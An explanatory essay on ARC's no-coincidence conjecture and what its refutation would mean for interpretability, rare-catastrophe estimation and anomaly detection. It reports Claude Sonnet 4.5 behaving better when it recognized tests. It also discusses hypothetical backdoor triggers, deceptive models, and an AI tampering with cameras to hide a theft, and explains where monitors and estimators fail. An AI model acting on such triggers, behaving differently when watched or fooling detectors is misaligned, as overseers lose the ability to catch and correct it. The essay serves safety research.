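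The 432-weight network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It reads them one at a time and has 16 neurons to store information between steps. ARC worked out roughly what five of these neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another records how much the latest number raises that maximum. Others compute the maximum with a particular recent number left out. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

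These five neurons have few strong connections to the rest of the network, so ARC could study them separately. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and ARC hasn't worked out what they do. It also hasn't accounted for the errors in its approximate descriptions, which matter more as the neurons become more complex.

ARC used what it had learned to build by hand a 22-neuron network that does the same task with 99% accuracy. But the trained network may work differently, and ARC couldn't match most of its neurons to neurons in the hand-built design. ARC still has no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that can compete with sampling, and would consider one a major research breakthrough.

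This failure shows that current methods are weak, even on a network about 2.4 billion times smaller than Kimi K2. An explanation may still exist. At 32 bits each, the weights take up about 14,000 bits, so an explanation could contain thousands of separate observations and still meet ARC's standard. People looking for a few readable features could easily miss it.

ARC can't attribute the difficulty to facts about the world either. It chose these tasks partly because the tasks and their inputs are exactly defined, so the network has no facts to memorize, such as "Obama" following "Barack".

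Matolcsi would be extremely impressed and surprised by a single method that could explain several networks doing different tasks. Explaining networks that all do the same task would persuade him less, because the method might not work on other tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet have such a general method. About five months after ARC released the collection, the ARC researcher admitted that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice. ARC can estimate the behavior of wide random networks automatically, without advice, and can explain a few tiny trained networks by hand, but it hasn't yet combined the two into an automatic method for trained networks.

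## What each ambition of interpretability would lose

Interpretability researchers want explanations for different purposes, and few of those purposes require every network to have an explanation. The table shows what each of five ambitions would lose under each grade of refutation. It leaves out the first grade, a flaw in the conjecture's wording, because that would not affect any of them.

| Ambition | What must have an explanation | Some or most circuits with P unexplained (grades 2 and 3) | Most random-weight networks with such a property unexplained (grade 4) | Most trained networks unexplained (grade 5) |
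|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find readable mechanisms for particular behaviors | The chosen behaviors | No loss | No loss | Loses some behaviors, probably not all |
| Explain a whole network | Everything the network computes | Loses the general argument that an explanation exists | Loses that argument for neural networks too | Fails for most networks |
| Prove bounds on behavior | Each bound, by a proof | Loses short proofs for every safe circuit, which few people expected | Loses short proofs for most of these networks | Loses tight bounds for most networks |
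| Estimate the rate of rare catastrophes | Every correlation that matters to the rate | Loses the argument for a worst-case guarantee | Loses accurate estimates for these unusual networks | Loses accurate estimates for most networks |
| Detect outputs produced for unusual reasons | The model's normal behavior | Loses the argument that a baseline always exists | Loses that argument for neural networks too | Loses the baseline for most networks |

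### Mechanisms for particular behaviors

Researchers who study one behavior only need that behavior to have a mechanism they can find. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked this awareness. When they subtracted it, misbehavior rose to about 8%.

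They could do this without knowing how most of the model works. Even a refutation of the fifth grade might not have stopped them, because a network whose overall performance has no short explanation can still have one direction that tracks whether it is being tested.

A behavior with no short explanation of any kind has no short human-readable explanation either. ARC therefore expects that whatever blocks its own plans would probably block mechanistic interpretability too. Suppose a model predicts that a human face will appear on camera, and one neuron represents whether a person is standing there. Finding that neuron is the hard part, whether the explanation is for a person or a program. If the model represents the person's presence in a more complicated way, both kinds of researcher have to find that representation instead.

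AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that simplified accounts lose the long tail of edge cases, where the risks often are. Most refutations of the conjecture would not undermine partial interpretability, because partial explanations were never meant to cover those cases.

### Explaining a whole network

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. A commenter argued that even a perfect answer to a single question requires complete knowledge of the network, because you have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it overturns your answer. The whole-network ambition therefore depends on explanations existing everywhere, while someone studying a few behaviors can skip the ones that don't make sense.

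Some skeptics think that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations grow so fast that they become useless. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford answers that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Biologists, he adds, aren't discouraged. The conjecture would give a more precise answer for circuits, since it bounds how fast explanations grow. If it is false, interpretability loses that answer, but Potts's comparison with biology is unaffected.

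A trained network isn't entirely closed, however, because it contains facts from its training data. Matolcsi pointed out in 2025 that some of these facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no explanation inside the network, so ARC has to accept them as given.

Matolcsi worried about where this would stop. If ARC can accept "Obama follows Barack" as a regularity in the data, it could also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to", and then the explanation would not help against a model that only pretends to behave nicely. He saw the same difficulty with tools, because when a model answers questions by running code or searching the web, its accuracy depends on facts about the code interpreter and the web that its weights don't contain.

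Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC expected to treat some logical facts as unexplained regularities too, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. Christiano agrees that this was alarming, because it left no clear reason to treat "the model tells the truth" differently. ARC now expects to explain purely computational systems in full and accepts only facts about the data as given, such as "the calculator gives accurate results". It would learn these facts separately, using ordinary machine learning to predict the quantities the explanation needs.

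The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would use samples to learn how often people ask for homework help, but it doesn't trust samples of the model's own behavior. One of its researchers explains that training may have optimized the model to fool people, while nothing has optimized the world's data to do so. In a simple case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. ARC would estimate the average from samples of the inputs, then calculate the model's expected output from its weights. This is more accurate than running the model on the same samples and averaging the results.

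Christiano's reply makes the agenda clearer, but also more vulnerable to a refutation. Under its old position, ARC could have attributed an inexplicable behavior to the data, but now an inexplicable behavior in a purely computational system counts against the whole approach. Christiano welcomes this because it means ARC will succeed or fail sooner. He concedes that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model, and has done less work on this. But he expects that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail on networks in well-defined computational settings, where facts about the world can't explain the failure.

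### Proving bounds on behavior

Proving that a particular network rarely fails requires only that a proof exists for that network, as one did for each of the small transformers studied by Gross and colleagues. Refuting the conjecture would not invalidate any proof that has already been found.

A method that gives every safe network a short proof of its safety would require much more than the conjecture. Networks can imitate logic gates, so such a method would imply that NP equals coNP. Any refutation beyond the first grade would disprove that equality and so rule out the method. Most complexity theorists already believe no such method exists.

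Even if the conjecture were true, it wouldn't guarantee safety. ARC's verifier has to accept the circuits with n idle wires, about 63% of which lack property P. If every input that breaks P caused a catastrophe, most of these accepted circuits would have an input that causes one. Accepting them is fine when the goal is to explain a coincidence, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely a catastrophe is.

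A grade-five refutation would do the most damage to attempts to prove things about real models. A short proof of a tight bound on a network's behavior would also serve as advice for correcting a bad estimate, so if no such advice exists for most trained networks, neither do the proofs. Looser bounds might still be provable.

### Estimating rare catastrophes

In ARC's basic setup, a detector, perhaps a slow and careful system made of weaker AI models, classifies each output as catastrophic or not. One process searches for kinds of input that raise the estimated rate of catastrophe, while another trains the model to lower that rate. To do this, the developer must estimate rates too low to measure by sampling. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi supposes that the developer can run the model only 10,000 times. If none of the runs ends in catastrophe, the rate could be one in 100,000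 or one in a trillion.

ARC hopes to do better by using the model's structure. Suppose the detector raises the alarm only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one output in a million. If they are independent, the rate of catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas measuring the combined rate directly would take about 10¹⁸.

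Now suppose the conditions have a common cause that the estimator leaves out. On one input in 100 million, a trigger makes all three conditions hold. The trigger accounts for only 1% of the times that each condition holds, so each still looks like a one-in-a-million event. But the true rate of catastrophe is now about 10⁻⁸, ten billion times the estimate. If people query the model a billion times a day, the estimator predicts one catastrophe in about 2.7 million years, but about ten happen each day. The 3 million samples have only about a 3% chance of including the trigger.

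Advice that describes the trigger would fix this. The estimator would treat inputs with and without the trigger separately and get

10⁻⁸ × 1 + (0.99 × 10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 10⁻⁸.

Without the advice, the error grows with the number of conditions. If the detector checked ten conditions and the trigger satisfied all of them, the estimate would fall to 10⁻⁶⁰ while the true rate stayed at 10⁻⁸.

A correlation can also come from the world instead of the model. Matolcsi imagines an AI that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. People who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, and the model's weights need not reflect that correlation. ARC answers that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's implicit knowledge. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but thinks it makes the method much less useful for predicting ordinary misbehavior, since a model may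 not have even implicit knowledge of how often something will trigger that misbehavior.

ARC's conjecture is about the opposite error from the one in the example. A circuit with property P has no hits, although a simple estimate predicts 2ⁿ. If a hit is a catastrophe, an estimator without advice will overestimate the number of catastrophes for such a circuit, and the direct result would be a false alarm about a safe model.

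When the estimate is too low, short evidence of the error exists whether or not the conjecture is true. Suppose the inputs in the example are strings of 100 bits, all equally likely, so there are about 10³⁰ of them. At the estimated rate, about 10¹² cause a catastrophe, and at the true rate about 10²² do. Use a randomly chosen rule to give each input one of 10¹⁷ labels, and pick one label. If the estimate were right, there would be only a 1 in 100,000 chance that any catastrophic input had that label. At the true rate, about 100,000 of them do. One catastrophic input with the right label is therefore strong evidence that the estimate is far too low, and a computer can check it quickly. (Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser used this trick in the 1980s to show that a set is large.)

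But finding that input would take about 10²⁵ random tries, so the evidence is useless in practice. The evidence also wouldn't reveal the trigger, so it might not count as mechanistic in ARC's sense. So for underestimates, the greater danger is that nobody can find the evidence, which was also the problem with obfuscated circuits.

Even a perfect estimator would not help prevent some catastrophes. In an example of Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a public 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored. Any test distribution that people construct will almost never include those factors, so the correct estimate of the probability of catastrophe on that distribution is practically zero, and training the model to lower it does nothing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the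 year is 2032. Such failures can go from extremely rare to common when circumstances change. Hilton thinks looking inside the model is more promising for such failures than testing it from outside.

Matolcsi was pessimistic in 2025 partly because ARC's method had done worse than importance sampling, which draws extra samples where failures are more likely and then corrects for the oversampling. ARC's later results on wide random networks are much better, but they don't involve a trained model with a trigger. ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so even rare exceptions to the conjecture would matter if a deceptive model could be one of them.

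### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) illustrates this goal with an AI that guards a diamond. In a carefully chosen set of examples, the cameras always show the diamond in its vault because it is there. ARC would explain why the AI's actions lead to this picture. If the AI later steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras, they still show the diamond in the vault, but for a different reason. The detector should then raise an alarm, because the usual explanation no longer applies.

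Telling whether a diamond is safe or its picture has been faked requires a more specific explanation than the conjecture guarantees. The random bits used to obfuscate a circuit can satisfy ARC's verifier, and a training record can show where a network came from, but neither would help make this distinction.

Telling two mechanisms apart can also be difficult in simple cases. The hard case in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, you pick a random number a below n and check whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. Every prime passes for every a, and so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Composite numbers like this, called Carmichael numbers, are rare, but they pass for a different reason than primes do. A good anomaly detector should separate the two kinds. Mathematicians have other tests that do, but ARC wants to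 know whether an automatic method could derive such a test from the Fermat test itself.

ARC thinks alignment has a deeper problem if no efficient method can distinguish the mechanisms. Even if every action were labeled correctly, nobody could train a model to tell which actions keep people safe and which only make them look safe on camera.

Matolcsi doubts that "the usual reason" has a clear meaning. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI defends it with a swarm of its own. The examples contained nothing like this, so the detector may raise an alarm although the AI did its job. The detector may also miss a theft by a scheming AI. If the AI behaved well in the examples to gain power, and then steals the diamond to gain power, its reason is in one sense the same.

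ARC's idea for distinguishing tampering from honest but unusual behavior is to remove half of the AI's actions and see whether the cameras still agree. If the AI is honest, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will agree. If it tampers, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty vault. However, an honest AI might be protecting the cameras from a robber who tampers with them, and removing half of its actions would produce the same disagreement. Matolcsi knew of no solution to this.

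According to the Alignment Research Center researcher, by 2026 nobody had turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC had mostly set it aside. A refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture would therefore be a minor setback by comparison. Only a refutation of the fifth grade would directly remove the explanation of the model's normal behavior that the detector needs.

### What researchers could do after a refutation

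ARC could restrict its claims to trained networks. It would first need to state the restricted claim formally, then give a reason why training avoids the unexplained cases. That reason would also have to cover models that learned to deceive people during training, since those are the most dangerous. As a narrower fallback, in case it can't distinguish arbitrary mechanisms, ARC has considered looking for special features of the difference between keeping people safe and fooling them. ARC also writes that it would be valuable to have methods that find explanations in practice, even if they fail in the worst case, and concrete examples of what makes explanations hard to find.

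A second response is to train networks to be explainable. No refutation of the first four grades would rule this out, because it requires only one explainable network for each useful task. Gao's team trains sparse networks, which lack most connections. He reports that they perform some behaviors with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas a well-known explanation of a similarly complex behavior in an ordinary network involved more than 1,500 attention channels. But Gao writes that this approach can't itself scale to the most capable models, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Training networks to be explainable might also reduce their performance.

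Behavioral testing requires no explanation, but it takes many samples to rule out rare failures. If 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, you can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean 300,000 failures in a billion queries. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million tests without a failure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that searching for bad inputs doesn't solve this problem, because there are too many inputs to search thoroughly.

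A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that looks safe may occasionally produce a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that current safety evaluations neglect this risk, and proposes a way to measure it. Better sampling methods make testing more efficient, but the results apply to real use only if the tests resemble it and the model behaves the same way in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in tests, and researchers needed interpretability to show by how much.

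### What interpretability groups aim for now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for complete understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete reverse-engineering as still far out of reach. The team now chooses projects by whether they make progress on a measurable task connected to safety. It doesn't rule out that more ambitious goals could work with time, and it doesn't ask others to stop pursuing them. One reason for the change was its experience with sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity into interpretable parts. The team spent much of 2024 improving them on technical measures, and later concluded that it would have learned more by testing whether they helped with real tasks.

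Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. He also said he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees that some people want. A refutation would hardly affect this position, because the team reached it through practical experience and doesn't rely on complete explanations.

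Gao still aims for full understanding, though he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI's whole interpretability team. He admits it might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. His main reasons are that understanding a mechanism helps distinguish models that behave alike, and that the knowledge is more likely to carry over to future systems.

Anthropic's interpretability team emphasizes practical uses. Its 2026 research page describes applying the team's methods to real models to detect unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning. In one project, the team trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more optimistic about what is possible. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that everything happening in a network is there to observe if researchers knew how to look. This is also true of an obfuscated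 circuit, where every gate is visible but the explanation may still be infeasible to find.

ARC would lose the most from a refutation, because it still aims for complete explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that his main focus for the next six months is building techniques to find mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and address misalignment.

### What a proof would leave undone

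A proof of the conjecture would show that a suitable verifier exists for reversible circuits. ARC would still have to extend the result to neural networks and find the advice while a model trains. Training against catastrophes also requires an estimate of how often they happen, so ARC would need a different kind of algorithm from the verifier, which only accepts or rejects.

That estimate depends on what inputs the model will receive. The Alignment Research Center has only begun to work on real-world data, though one of its researchers thinks the remaining questions are now fairly well defined.

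ARC would also need a precise definition of a good outcome, which the researcher calls the most neglected part of the agenda. One difficulty is rewarding an AI for making the world better, as the user will eventually judge it, without also rewarding it for changing that judgment. A catastrophe detector has a similar weakness, because a more capable model may produce catastrophic outputs that the detector classifies as safe. The estimator could then calculate the rate of alarms perfectly and still put a dangerous model's probability of catastrophe close to zero.
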